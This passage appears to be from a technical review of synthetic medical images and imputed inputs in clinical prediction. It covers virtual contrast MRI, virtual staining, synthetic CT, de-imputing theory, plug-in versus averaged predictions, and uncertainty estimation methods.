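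In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) asked four breast radiologists to compare real and synthetic contrast images side by side in 40 cases. In 30.0% of the 160 assessments, the radiologists judged that relying on the synthetic image would have caused a major change in the patient's management. In another 34.4%, they judged that it would have changed the diagnosis slightly but not the plan. The paper's headline result, that synthetic images supported the same decisions in 70% of cases, includes this second group.

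The radiologists were judging hypothetical decisions with the real scan in front of them, so the 30% is not a measured rate of harm, but it is still high for a test meant to replace an injection. Lesion type was preserved best, with descriptions agreeing in 86.2% of assessments (kappa 0.72). Agreement was only moderate for the lesion's margins (kappa 0.45) and internal enhancement (kappa 0.43).

### Prostate MRI with one sequence replaced

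The strongest evidence for synthetic MRI comes from a larger study in which most of each examination was real. In *A cross-modal generative model for incomplete and degraded prostate MRI*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate one missing sequence from the two or three others. In a blinded study of 1,000 cases, three radiologists rated real and synthetic images on five-point scales. The researchers decided beforehand that a synthetic sequence would count as no worse than a real one if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall quality stayed above −0.5 points.

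| Generated sequence | Difference from real (points) | 95% confidence interval | Met the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted | −0.32 | −0.40 to −0.24 | Yes |
| Diffusion (DWI) | −0.38 | −0.46 to −0.30 | Yes |
| ADC map | −0.40 | −0.48 to −0.32 | Yes |
| T1-weighted | −0.46 | −0.55 to −0.37 | No |

This part of the study measured how good the images looked. To test diagnosis, Ma and colleagues used a separate set of 200 patients with biopsy results or clinical follow-up. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader ranks a random patient with significant cancer above a random patient without it, was 0.860 with real images and 0.841 with synthetic ones. Sensitivity fell from 86% to 84%, and specificity from 82% to 81%.

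These losses are much smaller than in the mammography study. The confidence interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.048 to +0.010, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a slight gain. The whole interval is above −0.05, but Ma and colleagues treat that limit as exploratory and do not claim to have shown that the synthetic images are diagnostically equivalent.

The model succeeds partly because scanners derive ADC maps, which show how freely water moves, from diffusion images. When the model generates one from the other, the input already contains much of the target. Ma and colleagues therefore report these tasks separately from the harder task of generating T2-weighted anatomy. They also excluded 272 cases, most often because of missing sequences, severe artefacts or mismatched sequences. The model may do worse on such cases, which are among those where a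 hospital would most want to use it.

The researchers also used the model to restore scans with artefacts, and radiologists reviewed the results for safety problems. The radiologists suspected a false lesion in 1.4% of the restored images. A lesion had become harder to see in 3.6% and had been partly erased in 2.3%. As in the mammography study, losing real lesions was a bigger problem than adding false ones.

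### Virtual stains for transplant biopsies

Pathologists usually stain a thin slice of tissue with chemicals before examining it under a microscope. In virtual staining, the microscope records the faint light that unstained tissue gives off when illuminated, and a neural network turns this image into one that looks chemically stained. *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* (Li, Pillar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pathologists would reach the same conclusion about organ rejection from virtual and chemical stains.

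Three pathologists read each case without knowing which kind of stain they were looking at. If they disagreed, a fourth also voted. The verdicts from the two kinds of stain matched in 14 of 17 lung cases (82.4%) and 22 of 24 heart cases (91.7%). Li and colleagues regard agreement of roughly 80% to 95% as strong evidence of equivalence, because pathologists often disagree about transplant biopsies even with ordinary stains.

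The samples are too small to support so strong a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the lung result runs from about 59% to 94%. The percentages also leave out six lung cases and four heart cases in which the pathologists' votes tied. These were probably the hardest cases, where a difference between the stains would matter most. The researchers had also excluded four lung cases because the chemical stain was poor. This may have worked against virtual staining, because the pathologists rated its images of those cases more highly.

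Virtual staining still has an advantage over virtual contrast. The microscope has already recorded the tissue the pathologist needs to examine, including the position and shape of its cells, so the network mainly has to recolour it. A contrast scan records how blood and the injected contrast agent move through tissue, and an unenhanced scan contains only indirect signs of this movement. However, virtual staining can go wrong, and pathologists do not always recognise a false stain, as discussed in a later section.

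### Why similarity scores do not establish accuracy

Most papers on image synthesis report how closely the generated images match the real ones. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and averages the results over the whole image. Identical images score 1.

A similarity score averaged over the whole image can hide a missing lesion. A round lesion 10 mm across covers less than 0.1% of a slice 350 mm square. If a generator replaced the lesion with normal tissue and reproduced everything else perfectly, the SSIM would fall by a few thousandths at most. Ma and colleagues' model beat its strongest competitors by an average SSIM margin of 0.020, several times larger than that drop, and they warn against treating even this gain as a measure of diagnostic value.

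Osuala and colleagues show how little the SSIM score may depend on the contrast agent. They compared real contrast scans with their synthetic versions and with the original unenhanced scans. The synthetic images had an average SSIM of 0.726, and the unenhanced scans scored 0.705. Scans with and without contrast share nearly all their anatomy, so a high score mainly shows that the breast is the right shape. Another common measure, average absolute pixel error, reversed the ranking, with the unenhanced scans closer to the real contrast scans (66.1 against 85.6 for the synthetic images).

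Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave synthetic images to a program that outlines tumours. They measured the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones with the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. The program was trained on real contrast scans and scored 0.68 on them, but only 0.17 on unenhanced scans. Synthetic images from two competing methods with high SSIM raised the score only to 0.22 and 0.30, while images from the researchers' own method raised it to 0.51.

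Readers' opinions of image quality are also an unreliable guide. In the prostate study, generated T2-weighted images had the lowest SSIM, but radiologists rated them closest to real images. In the breast study by Joshi and colleagues, a reader's rating of image quality did not independently predict whether the synthetic image would change the patient's management. Three other factors did: readers were more likely to expect a serious change when the case was difficult or the image looked synthetic to them, and less likely to when they had more experience. A synthetic appearance probably overlaps with poor quality, so quality may still matter.

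Studies can also compare how often certain features appear in real and synthetic images. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two radiologists in specialist training described lesions in 130 real and 130 synthetic images. The frequencies of lesion shapes and enhancement patterns did not differ significantly between the two groups. The readers could still tell real from synthetic images moderately well, with AUCs of 0.787 and 0.775.

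Synthetic images can be wrong about individual patients even when the proportions are similar. The generator in the earlier lesion example drew bright lesions in the right proportion of patients, but mostly in the wrong ones, so comparing totals would not reveal the errors. Researchers have to compare the real and synthetic results for each patient to detect them.

### Accelerated scans and the value of a check

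Some methods can use the patient's own measurements to check an image. Accelerated MRI is one of them. The scanner collects only part of the usual data, and software reconstructs the full image. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, explain that many methods look for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

Here y is the scanner data, and A maps an image to the data it would produce. The first term penalises images that conflict with the measurements, the second expresses the prior, and λ sets the balance between them.

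In the second fastMRI challenge, in 2020, research teams competed to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete data. The top entries were neural networks trained *end to end*, meaning they learned directly from pairs of incomplete data and finished images. Such networks also led the CMRxRecon challenge in 2024. Heckel and colleagues caution that these rankings depend on the task and the measure of quality. Some of the best current networks alternate between removing artefacts and adjusting the image to fit the scanner's data more closely.

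Cross-modal synthesis cannot make this correction because no data exist for the missing scan. Even in accelerated MRI, the correction does not change the null-space component, the part of the image that the measurements do not determine.

### Synthetic CT for dose planning and PET correction

Synthetic CT is more promising because its users often need only a sum or an average from the image. For example, radiotherapy planners need to know how strongly the tissue along each beam absorbs radiation. CT shows this well and MRI does not, but a network can estimate a CT scan from an MRI scan. Doctors can still outline the tumour on the real MRI scan, so the synthetic image does not need to show disease.

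PET correction works in a similar way. The scanner detects pairs of photons that leave the body in opposite directions, and the body absorbs or scatters some of them. The share of pairs that get through is e^(−μL), where μ is the strength of this effect per centimetre and L is the path length. For water, μ is about 0.096 per centimetre, so about 15% of pairs get through 20 cm. Software multiplies the signal by about 6.8 to make up for the loss.

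If the synthetic CT makes one centimetre of that path 5% too dense, the total μL rises from 1.92 to about 1.925, and the corrected signal is wrong by only 0.5%. If the network swaps two patches of tissue along the path, the correction for that path does not change, because it depends only on the sum. In a diagnostic scan, the same error could make a lesion appear in the wrong place.

Larger errors still matter. If the network mistakes one centimetre of bone for soft tissue, and bone blocks 50% more photons than soft tissue, the corrected signal is about 5% too low. A patient with a metal implant or unusual anatomy may also differ too much from the training cases for the network to produce an accurate scan. Such errors can bias every measurement along the affected photon paths, even if the PET image looks normal.

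Hospitals can measure how much these errors change the radiation dose. A physicist can calculate the same radiotherapy plan on the synthetic CT and on a real CT of the same patient, then compare the doses to the tumour and nearby organs. The hospital can set a tolerance in advance and repeat the test after a change of scanner or software. If it stops taking real CT scans, it loses this direct check for new patients, but it can still make rougher ones, such as comparing the bones in the synthetic CT with the X-ray images that staff take to position the patient for treatment.

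### Which tasks tolerate synthesis

Synthetic scans are safest when the user needs a coarse quantity that the real input largely determines and that someone can check, as is often the case in dose planning. None of these conditions holds when a reader is looking for a small, rare lesion that shows up only in the missing scan, because the lesion has little effect on average scores and the reader cannot tell that it is absent from the synthetic one.

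A synthetic image can suit one task and not another. Readers in Ma and colleagues' study accepted generated ADC maps as images, but the researchers warn against measuring ADC values from them without separate calibration. They also point out that a generated T1-weighted image cannot show how a contrast agent would move through the prostate over time.

The choice also depends on which real tests the patient can have. For a patient who can safely have contrast, the synthetic scan would replace a real one, and the breast studies suggest that this can reduce sensitivity. A patient with a severe allergy to the agent cannot have the real contrast scan, so the relevant comparison is between unenhanced scans with and without the virtual image. Liebert and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. The doctor could also order a different real test, such as an ultrasound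 or a biopsy.

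## When a predictive model can use imputed inputs and when it fails

A radiologist reads a synthetic scan much as if it were a real one. But developers can train a predictive model on thousands of records with the same kind of gap, so it can learn what usually happened to patients whose value was filled in. In the most favourable conditions, even a crude imputation does not reduce the model's accuracy.

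### Why a crude fill can be enough

In a hypothetical group of patients whose records are otherwise identical, a blood marker Z is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Patients with a marker of 4 or less have a 5% risk of a serious event, and patients above 4 have a 60% risk. Half of the group never had the marker measured, for reasons unrelated to their health, and the hospital's software enters 3.000 for each of them.

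About 15.9% of the unmeasured patients have a marker above 4, so their overall event rate is

0.841 × 5% + 0.159 × 60% ≈ 13.7%

A flexible model trained on the completed table can learn this rate if there are enough records. Among patients with an entry of exactly 3.000, 13.7% had the event, compared with only 5% of patients with 2.98 or 3.02, so the model learns to return 13.7% at 3.000 and 5% on either side. For a patient without a measurement, 13.7% is the best probability anyone could give. The entry works as a code for "not measured", so its distance from many patients' real values does no harm.

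*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that values are missing at random, that developers fill gaps with the same constant in training and deployment, and that the learning method is *universally consistent*, which means it approaches the best possible predictor as the amount of data grows, whatever the data's distribution. The model's predictions then converge to E(y | o, m), the average outcome given the observed values and the mask. The choice of constant makes no difference in the limit, although a value outside the variable's real range has a slight technical advantage.

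Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, extended the proof to almost any smooth rule for filling in values, to any number of missing inputs, and to data that are missing not at random. Their argument is geometric. A complete record with three inputs, for example, can lie anywhere in a three-dimensional space. If one value is missing and a rule computes it from the other two, the record must lie on a particular surface. With two values missing it lies on a curve, and with all three missing it lies at a single point. The surfaces for different missing inputs usually cross only along lines, so the position of nearly every filled-in record shows which values were missing. The proof does not cover rules under which two of these surfaces coincide over an area.

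*Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) calls it *de-imputing* when a predictive model identifies which values the software filled in. With unlimited data, such a model therefore does best with fills it can easily distinguish from observed values, whereas estimating an average or a regression coefficient requires plausible fills.

### When a measured value looks like a filled one

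De-imputing fails if real patients share the filled-in value. Let η be the share of similar patients whose value is missing, and p the share with a real measurement equal to the fill. When the model meets an entry equal to the fill, the chance that the value was missing is

α = η / (η + p)

Bertsimas and colleagues show that the model's prediction at that entry is a weighted average of two groups' average outcomes, with weight α on the unmeasured patients and 1 − α on the patients who really have that value. Unmeasured patients therefore get the best possible prediction only if α is 1 or the two groups have the same average outcome.

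Laboratories round their results, so this can easily go wrong. If the laboratory reports the marker to one decimal place, about 4% of the measured patients have a real result of 3.0. With half of the group unmeasured, α is about 0.96, and the model predicts a risk of 13.4% for everyone with an entry of 3.0. That is nearly right for the unmeasured patients but far too high for the measured ones, whose risk is 5%. If only 2% of the group is unmeasured, α falls to about 0.34 and the model predicts 8% for everyone with that entry, which is too low for the unmeasured patients.

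Giving the model the mask as an extra input removes both errors. It also helps when the pattern of missing values is itself informative. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated data in which the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself, and found that adding the mask markedly improved neural networks trained on imputed data.

Categorical inputs such as blood group or smoking status are more exposed to this problem, because analysts often fill gaps with the most frequent category, which many real patients have. Bertsimas and colleagues compared this practice with using a separate "missing" category on 41 datasets. With simulated outcomes, filling in the most frequent category lowered average accuracy by 0.027 to 0.057, depending on the setting. With real outcomes, available for 35 of the datasets, they found no significant effect. They suggest that small samples or a limited choice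 of models may have mattered more there.

For numerical inputs, the study compared filling in missing values with the plain average and with *mice*, a widely used method that estimates each missing value from the others. Across 52 datasets, mean accuracy did not differ significantly in five of the seven settings, and *mice* did slightly worse in the other two. The comparison was a little unfair to *mice* because the software could not guarantee the same filling rule for the training and test data, which the theorems require.

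### Plug-in and averaged predictions

If developers instead train a model on complete records, and software fills the gaps only when the hospital uses it, the training data contain no records in which 3.000 stands for a missing marker. The model therefore treats the entry as a measurement and returns 5%.

This is a *plug-in prediction*, made by inserting one recovered value as if someone had measured it. An *averaged prediction* runs the same model on all the plausible values of the missing input and weights the results by their probability. In the marker example, it comes to 13.7%. If doctors treat patients whose risk is 10% or more, the plug-in prediction leads them to withhold treatment and the averaged prediction leads them to give it. Among 1,000 unmeasured patients, the plug-in predictions add up to 50 events, but about 137 would occur. (Whether the doctor should measure the marker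 first is a separate decision, which a later section covers.)

The error arises because a single value does not account for the patients, about one in six, whose marker is above 4. A better single estimate would not fix this, because 3 is already the mean, the median and the most likely value of the marker.

Josse and colleagues give a simpler case. An input x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the outcome averages x². When x is missing, the plug-in prediction squares the mean and gives (1/2)² = 1/4, while the correct average of x² is 1/3. For smooth relationships, Le Morvan and colleagues derive bounds on this error, which give roughly

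averaged − plug-in ≈ ½ × curvature × variance of the missing value

The variance here is conditional on the observed inputs. For x², the curvature is 2 and the variance is 1/12, so the formula gives 1/12, which is exactly the difference between 1/3 and 1/4.

Under the formula, a plug-in prediction is safe when the curvature or the variance is close to zero. The curvature is zero if the outcome rises in a straight line with the missing input, so the average value gives the right answer. The variance is close to zero if the other inputs almost determine the missing one. For example, plugging in yesterday's laboratory measurement of a slowly changing blood value may do little harm. A plug-in prediction does the most harm when an uncertain value lies near a point where the risk changes sharply, as in the marker example.

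Averaging lets a hospital keep a model trained on complete records. Josse and colleagues prove that averaging gives the best possible prediction if the values are missing at random and the conditional distribution of the missing input is correct. Software approximates the average by drawing several plausible values, running the model on each and averaging the results. Too few draws can reverse the decision. With five draws of the marker, there is a 42% chance that none exceeds 4, in which case the averaged prediction is 5% again. With 20 draws, the chance that the average falls below the 10% threshold is still about 15%, and with 200 draws it is under 1%.

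Le Morvan and colleagues compared plug-in prediction with retraining in a simulation with 50 inputs, 100,000 training cases and half of all entries deleted. They replaced each missing value with its exact mean given the observed values. The plug-in approach put these means into the true formula for complete data, so it had no estimation error. It came close to the best possible accuracy in most settings but failed where the inputs were only weakly correlated and the outcome changed sharply with them. A neural network trained on the same imputed values came close to the best possible accuracy in every setting.

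Averaging over imputed values can also fail, even when they are drawn from the correct distribution, if cases with missing values tend to have different outcomes. In another example from Josse and colleagues, the outcome averages x when x was measured and 3x when it was not. The mean of x is 1/2, so a model trained on the measured cases predicts 1/2 for an unmeasured case, with or without averaging, but the correct prediction is 3/2. Something similar could happen in a hospital where doctors base treatment on a test result, because patients who miss the test would also miss the treatment.

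### What can go wrong after a model learns from filled-in data

The theorems assume unlimited training data, but real training sets may be too small for a model to learn how to interpret each gap. In the marker example, the model has to learn an isolated spike at 3.000. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that such jumps are usually unavoidable when software fills each gap with its conditional mean and some records are complete. Jumps generally take more data to learn than smooth curves. Their simulation suggests that the problem is often mild, because a neural network came close to the best accuracy even though it cannot represent a true jump.

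The number of possible missingness patterns also grows quickly, since a table with d inputs has 2^d of them. The 39 routine blood values in the cancer study by Lübberstedt and colleagues have about 550 billion possible patterns. Most never occur, and many of the others may occur in only a few patients.

Imputation can also cause problems for simple models. Suppose the outcome is proportional to x, and x is missing whenever it is very high. Filling each gap with the overall average and fitting a straight line gives poor predictions, because the missing values are all well above that average. Bertsimas and colleagues found that a more flexible model could recover much of the lost accuracy, but only with many more cases. A straight line was enough when they chose the fill value and the line together.

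Replacing the imputer can also break a model that worked well. For example, the hospital might install new software that enters 2.95 for the unmeasured patients. This is about as good an estimate of the marker as 3, but the predictive model has learned that only 3.000 stands for a missing value and that a patient with 2.95 has a 5% risk. Every unmeasured patient's predicted risk would drop from 13.7% to 5%, below the treatment threshold, with no error message. Josse and colleagues warn of a similar mistake, in which analysts fill gaps in new data with the average of that data instead of the average used in training.

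A change in when doctors order the test is harder to notice. Suppose doctors skip the marker for patients who look well, and only 2% of those patients have a marker above 4, so their event rate is about 6.1%. A model trained on the filled-in table correctly learns this rate, even though the record doesn't include the doctors' impressions. The measured patients are more likely than the whole group to have a marker above 4, so averaging over their values would put the unmeasured patients' estimated event rate above 13.7% and lead to unnecessary treatment.

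Prediction can be easier when an input's value affects whether it is missing. In an extreme example from Bertsimas and colleagues, an input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome equals the input. If the input is missing exactly when it is 1, the model can predict the outcome without error from whether the input is missing. If a coin toss decides whether the input is missing, the average squared error is 1/8.

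The model then relies on doctors continuing to choose whom to test in the same way. If a shortage of test kits stops all measurement of the marker, the unmeasured group will include patients whom doctors would previously have tested. The event rate among unmeasured patients is then 13.7%, but the model still predicts 6.1%. A hospital can watch for a sudden rise in missing values, but the reasons for them can change while the rate stays the same. Josse and colleagues point out that research can itself cause such a change, because practitioners will probably measure certain variables more systematically if a study advises them to focus on those variables. A change in why values are missing can also make a model's stated uncertainty wrong, as a later section explains.

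### Models that accept gaps

Some models take incomplete records directly. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether the marker is above 4. Under a method called *missing incorporated in attribute*, the training software tries grouping the unmeasured patients at each question with the patients who have low values, with those who have high values, or in a separate branch. It keeps whichever option gives the smallest prediction error. In the marker example, the unmeasured patients could get their own branch, with a risk of 13.7%.

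Widely used software, including XGBoost and scikit-learn, offers this method. Josse and colleagues recommend it because it can handle both informative and uninformative gaps. But an ensemble of such trees performed poorly in simulations by Le Morvan and colleagues, possibly because trees are badly suited to smooth relationships.

A linear model can adapt to gaps as well. Bertsimas and colleagues let the weight on each input depend on which other inputs are missing:

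prediction = sum over inputs j of w_j(m) × (1 − m_j) × x_j

Here m_j is 1 if input j is missing, which removes that input from the sum. If a kidney test is missing, the model can put more weight on age. Developers can limit how the weights vary with the mask, so the model does not need a separate set of weights for each of the 2^d patterns of missing inputs. In tests on simulated and real data, this approach and a related one that learns the imputation and the predictor together performed about as well as standard imputation when data were missing at random. When the data were strongly not missing at random, they improved accuracy by 6%.

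NeuMiss, the network that Le Morvan and colleagues favour, lies between the two approaches. Its first layers use the mask to estimate the missing values, and its last layers make the prediction. Training adjusts both parts together to improve the prediction, so the estimates need not match the real values. NeuMiss was the most accurate of the practical methods in every simulated setting.

These models avoid the risk of a mismatched imputer, but their accuracy still depends on why values are missing. A decision tree that has learned a risk of 6.1% for unmeasured patients will make the same mistake during a shortage of test kits, when patients go unmeasured for a different reason.

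### Tests with recovered images and tables

The theorems concern tables of numbers. Developers of multimodal models face a similar choice when a whole modality, such as an image or a table, is missing. They can recover it or train the model to work without it. *Inference-Time Dynamic Modality Selection for Incomplete Multimodal Classification* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise called DyMo, which recovers every missing modality and then selects which ones to use in each case.

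DyMo first makes a prediction from the available inputs. It then tries each recovered modality and checks whether the case moves closer to the typical training example of the class the model now predicts. It adds the modality that brings the largest improvement, drops those that bring none, and repeats with the rest.

The table compares three approaches. "Present inputs only" refers to ModDrop, a training method that randomly removes inputs so that a network learns to predict without them. Du and colleagues applied it to DyMo's network design. The digit and car results are percentages of correct answers, and the heart results are AUCs multiplied by 100.

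| Task and missing inputs | Present inputs only | All recovered inputs | Inputs chosen by DyMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition, four of five images missing | 88.4 | 84.2 | 96.6 |
| Digit recognition, only a house-number photograph left | 82.5 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Car model, data table missing | 88.0 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| Coronary artery disease, data table missing | 69.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Heart attack, data table missing | 72.2 | 74.9 | 71.6 |

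On the digit tasks, the network was less accurate when it used every recovered input than when it used only the inputs that were present. The generator sometimes produced a clear image of the wrong digit, and the network could not discount it. On the car and heart tasks, the network was more accurate when it used every recovered input. The heart data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and combined MRI scans with a table of 75 items such as heart rate and drinking habits. Du and colleagues think the recovered tables were fairly consistently useful in the heart tasks.

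DyMo's selection brought clear gains on the digit and car tasks but not on the medical ones. When the whole table was missing, using all the inputs without selection gave higher scores than DyMo on both heart tasks. For heart attacks, DyMo scored slightly below the network that used only the MRI scan. Du and colleagues attribute this to a step that makes the selection more cautious. Without that step, DyMo's scores rose to 72.2 for coronary artery disease and 75.3 for heart attacks.

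Differences of a point or two between the first two columns of results should be read with caution, because the figures come from separate comparisons and the networks differed in training as well as in their use of recovered inputs. DyMo's rule also favours inputs that make a case look more typical of some class, so it can select a recovered image that is typical but wrong. Du and colleagues report that a small share of correct predictions became incorrect after the selection.

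A broader comparison gives less reason to expect gains from elaborate designs. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 published methods for combining modalities and tested them on nine datasets with between 2 and 23 modalities. Their baseline was a network that processes each available input separately, then combines the results with a transformer, a type of network that can handle a varying number of items. It uses a mask to skip missing inputs instead of generating them.

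They then estimated the probability that each method beats the baseline by more than 1%. Of the elaborate methods, Coupled Mamba had the highest probability, at about 30%, and a 67% probability of being practically equal to the baseline. Even the baseline did not reliably beat a model that used only the best single modality. The baseline had a 53% probability of being better by more than 1%, and the single-modality model had a 41% probability of being better.

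Rheude and colleagues also removed modalities from a hospital dataset of 10,345 cases with laboratory results, chest X-rays and ECGs. Three methods designed for missing modalities performed about as well as the baseline at every rate of missing data. One of them, IMDer, generates the missing data with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step. In a comparison of computing requirements on the same dataset, IMDer took 203 seconds per pass through the training data and reached an AUC of 0.617, while the baseline took 14.6 seconds and reached 0.655.

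This comparison may have favoured the baseline, because the researchers first found settings that suited it and then tuned the other methods from there. Tuning one method independently did not change their conclusions, however. The 19 methods do not include DyMo, and the nine datasets exclude artificial ones such as the digit tasks.

The study by Rheude and colleagues still gives a reason to doubt many published gains. None of the papers they surveyed systematically tuned the competing models' settings or tested whether differences were statistically significant, and only 11% used cross-validation, which repeats a test on different splits of the data. In one case, a method called AUG seemed to beat many others on recordings of actors expressing emotions, but the same actors were in both the training and the test data. When Rheude and colleagues separated the actors and tuned every method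 the same way, the simple baseline matched or beat AUG.

A developer adding a generator to a medical model can run the same kind of check by training a masked model on the same patients and comparing the two. The comparison should use the patterns of missing inputs that occur in practice. In the heart tasks and the hospital test, the researchers removed the inputs themselves, so the results do not show how well either approach works when the missing inputs depend on which tests doctors order.

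## How models estimate the uncertainty of a recovered input

Averaging a prediction over the plausible values of a missing input requires a range of values, but models usually recover a scan or laboratory value as a single estimate. Developers can get the range by drawing several values from one model, training a model to predict the size of its own errors, or comparing several models. Each method misses some of the uncertainty, so developers often combine them.

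### Drawing several plausible values

For tables, statisticians often use *chained equations*, the method behind the *mice* software. Suppose some patients lack a creatinine result and others lack a potassium result. The software first fills every gap with a rough value. It then fits a regression that predicts creatinine from the other columns, and replaces each filled-in creatinine with the predicted value plus a random error of typical size. It does the same for potassium, using the new creatinine values, and repeats the cycle until the rough starting values no longer affect the results. The completed table is one draw, and running the procedure five times gives five tables with the same measured entries but different filled-in values.

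Good versions also vary the regression coefficients between runs, within a range consistent with the data, so the draws reflect some epistemic uncertainty. The draws still don't reflect errors in the form of the regression, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The standard version also assumes that values are missing at random.

For images, a *variational autoencoder* uses one network to turn the observed scan into a distribution over short numerical codes, and a second to turn a code into an image. Drawing several codes gives several images. These images miss any variation that the codes do not capture, which often includes fine texture.

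A diffusion model starts from random noise, so running it again with new noise produces a new draw. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that when a scanner measures only some of the lines in an image, the draws nearly agree on the measured lines and vary on the lines between them. But they vary only within what the model learned, so they can all miss a valid reconstruction that was absent from the training data.

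### Predicting a mean and a variance

A network can also predict its uncertainty directly. For each missing value z, it returns a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*:

loss = ½ log σ² + (z − μ)² / (2σ²)

The fraction penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the logarithm penalises one that is too large. If the squared error in similar cases averages 4, the network learns to predict a variance of 4, because the average loss is then 1.19, compared with 2.00 for a variance of 1 and 1.51 for a variance of 16.

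This method needs only one run per patient, but it assumes a bell curve. In the earlier lesion example, where every patient's brightness is either 100 or 0, the network would return a mean of 30 and a variance of 2,100. A bell curve with those values puts about a quarter of its probability below zero. The method usually treats each value separately, so it does not show which values rise and fall together. Nothing in the loss makes the network predict a large variance for a kind of patient it has never seen.

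### Comparing several models

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that developers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. Disagreement between them suggests epistemic uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* is a substitute that needs less computation. Many networks randomly switch off some of their units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, so each run uses a slightly different network.

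Both methods miss errors that all the networks share, such as those caused by a gap in the training data. They also miss aleatoric uncertainty unless each network predicts a variance or produces random draws. Koukoutegos, Sizikova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Synthetic Medical Images*, list this as a limitation of their study, which used ensembles and dropout on networks that outline lesions in mammograms.

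When each of K networks predicts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², developers can calculate the earlier split into aleatoric and epistemic variance:

total variance ≈ average of σₖ² + variance of μₖ between the networks

Suppose four networks estimate a missing haemoglobin result for two patients, and their predicted variances average 1.0 for each patient. For the typical patient, the predicted means are 12.0, 12.4, 11.6 and 12.0 g/dL. The variance between these means is 0.08, so the total variance is 1.08. For the unusual patient, the means are 9, 12, 14 and 13 g/dL. The variance between them is 3.5, so the total is 4.5. A single network would have predicted a variance of about 1 for both patients.

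For yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a point in a scan belongs to a lesion, *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) makes the same split using entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance. The two models in the lesion example gave chances of 10% and 50%. Their average chance, 30%, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The models' own entropies average 0.73 bits, and the remaining 0.15 bits come from their disagreement.

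The two parts of the uncertainty can be hard to separate in practice. Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, mapped both parts for generated CT scans. The two maps ranked the pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so separating them gave little indication of where more training data would help.

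### How the methods compared on generated CT scans

Ou and colleagues studied a diffusion model that generates a contrast-enhanced CT scan of the aorta from an ordinary one. The model also outlines the lumen, the channel that carries the blood. The researchers counted a pixel as wrong if this outline disagreed with an expert's outline from the real contrast scan. They then tested whether six methods of estimating uncertainty gave wrong pixels a higher uncertainty. The test set had 1,316 image slices from 20 patients.

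| Method | What varies | Chance that a wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a correct one | Correlation with error, by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Units switched off, and starting noise | 0.830 | 0.65 |
| HyperDiff | Weights supplied by a second network, and starting noise | 0.815 | 0.64 |
| Repeated draws | Starting noise | 0.809 | 0.60 |
| Altered inputs | Rotation, scale and framing of the real scan | 0.787 | 0.56 |
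| Ensemble | Four trained networks, and starting noise | 0.689 | 0.44 |
| BayesDiff | Weights of the last layer | 0.493 | −0.24 |

Dropout did best or nearly best on both measures and needed no extra training, because the model already used it. But it took 400 runs and 44 seconds per case. BayesDiff took 0.22 seconds per case, but it ranked pixels no better than chance, and the regions it rated more uncertain tended to have fewer errors.

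The result for dropout seems to conflict with earlier research. Moayedikia (2026) reviews that research in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* and reports that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty and that ensembles are generally better calibrated. Both findings can be true, because Ou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher in the right places, not whether its size was right. Their ensemble also had only four networks.

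The methods were better at finding bad scans than at ranking good ones. When failure was defined as a Dice overlap score below 0.65, four of the six methods gave a failed scan a higher uncertainty score than a successful one over 90% of the time. Their performance fell as the definition widened to include milder errors. A doctor could therefore use a high uncertainty score to reject badly wrong scans, but a low one would not show that a scan is accurate in detail.

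### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

Uncertainty about an input matters only if it changes the prediction. The simplest way to check is to run every draw of the input through the predictor and report all the results as well as their average.

For the hypothetical blood marker in the previous section, twenty draws might include three above the threshold of 4. The predictor then returns 5% seventeen times and 60% three times. The average is about 13%, and the spread shows that the prediction depends heavily on the unmeasured value. The plug-in prediction, which uses only the marker's mean, is 5% with no spread. For another patient, all twenty draws might give 13%, so the average is the same but the missing marker makes no difference to the prediction.

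Values from the same draw have to stay together. Kidney failure often raises both creatinine and potassium, so combining a high creatinine from one draw with a normal potassium from another could describe a very unlikely patient. The spread between draws does not include the predictor's own errors. Running 20 draws through each of five predictors gives 100 results that reflect uncertainty about both the input and the predictor.

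### Rubin's rule for population estimates

Researchers often use several completed tables to estimate something about a group, such as the average effect of a drug. Donald Rubin's rule combines the estimates from m tables:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

W is the variance of each table's estimate, averaged across the tables, and reflects the limited number of patients. B is the variance between the estimates and reflects the missing values. T is the total variance.

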